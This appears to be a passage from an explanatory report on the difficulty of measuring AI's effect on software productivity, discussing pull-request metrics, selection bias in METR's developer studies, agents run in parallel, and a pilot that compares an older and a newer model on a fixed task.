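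Suppose a company tells its developers to merge twice as many pull requests. They do, and the company later reverts the same share as before. That would be some evidence that quality held up, but the developers could have split the same work into smaller pull requests. The revert rate also reflects only faults that somebody notices and considers serious enough to undo. It would miss untidy code that makes the next change harder and bugs that a colleague quietly fixes.

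Even good code does not always become finished software. A release also requires review, testing and decisions about what to include, and people may not be able to do these any faster. Some of the extra code may go into projects that nobody finishes. In its own research, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks. A benchmark that measures how much code an agent can produce could overstate the agent's effect on finished software.

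A controlled experiment could separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. METR ran one in 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did tasks with and without AI, and found that the models of the time slowed them down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which more recent models seemed to speed developers up. Some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to make those tasks much faster, so the true benefit was probably larger than the data showed.

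To see how large this bias can be, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, five of them take half an hour each and the other five take 1.8 hours each. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours without AI and 11.5 with it, a speed-up of 1.7 times. If the developer keeps the first five out of the study because doing them by hand would waste time, the measured speed-up is 1.1 times.

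Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Three tasks that would take two hours each by hand might each take three hours with an agent. Each task looks slower with AI, but a developer who runs all three at once finishes in three hours instead of six. An experiment would have to measure everything the developer completes in a day, which again raises the problem of comparing different pieces of work.

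METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another design. METR randomly assigns each participant an older or a newer AI model and gives everyone eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a program that trains a language model. Participants never have to work without AI, and they can't hold back the tasks that suit it best. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

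This measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, which a buyer choosing between them needs to know, and it includes the user's part in the work. It can't show how much either model helps compared with using no model. The pilot also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical goal. A study of broader work would need many such tasks, with several people on each task for every model, so it would be even slower and more expensive than timing people for a human baseline.
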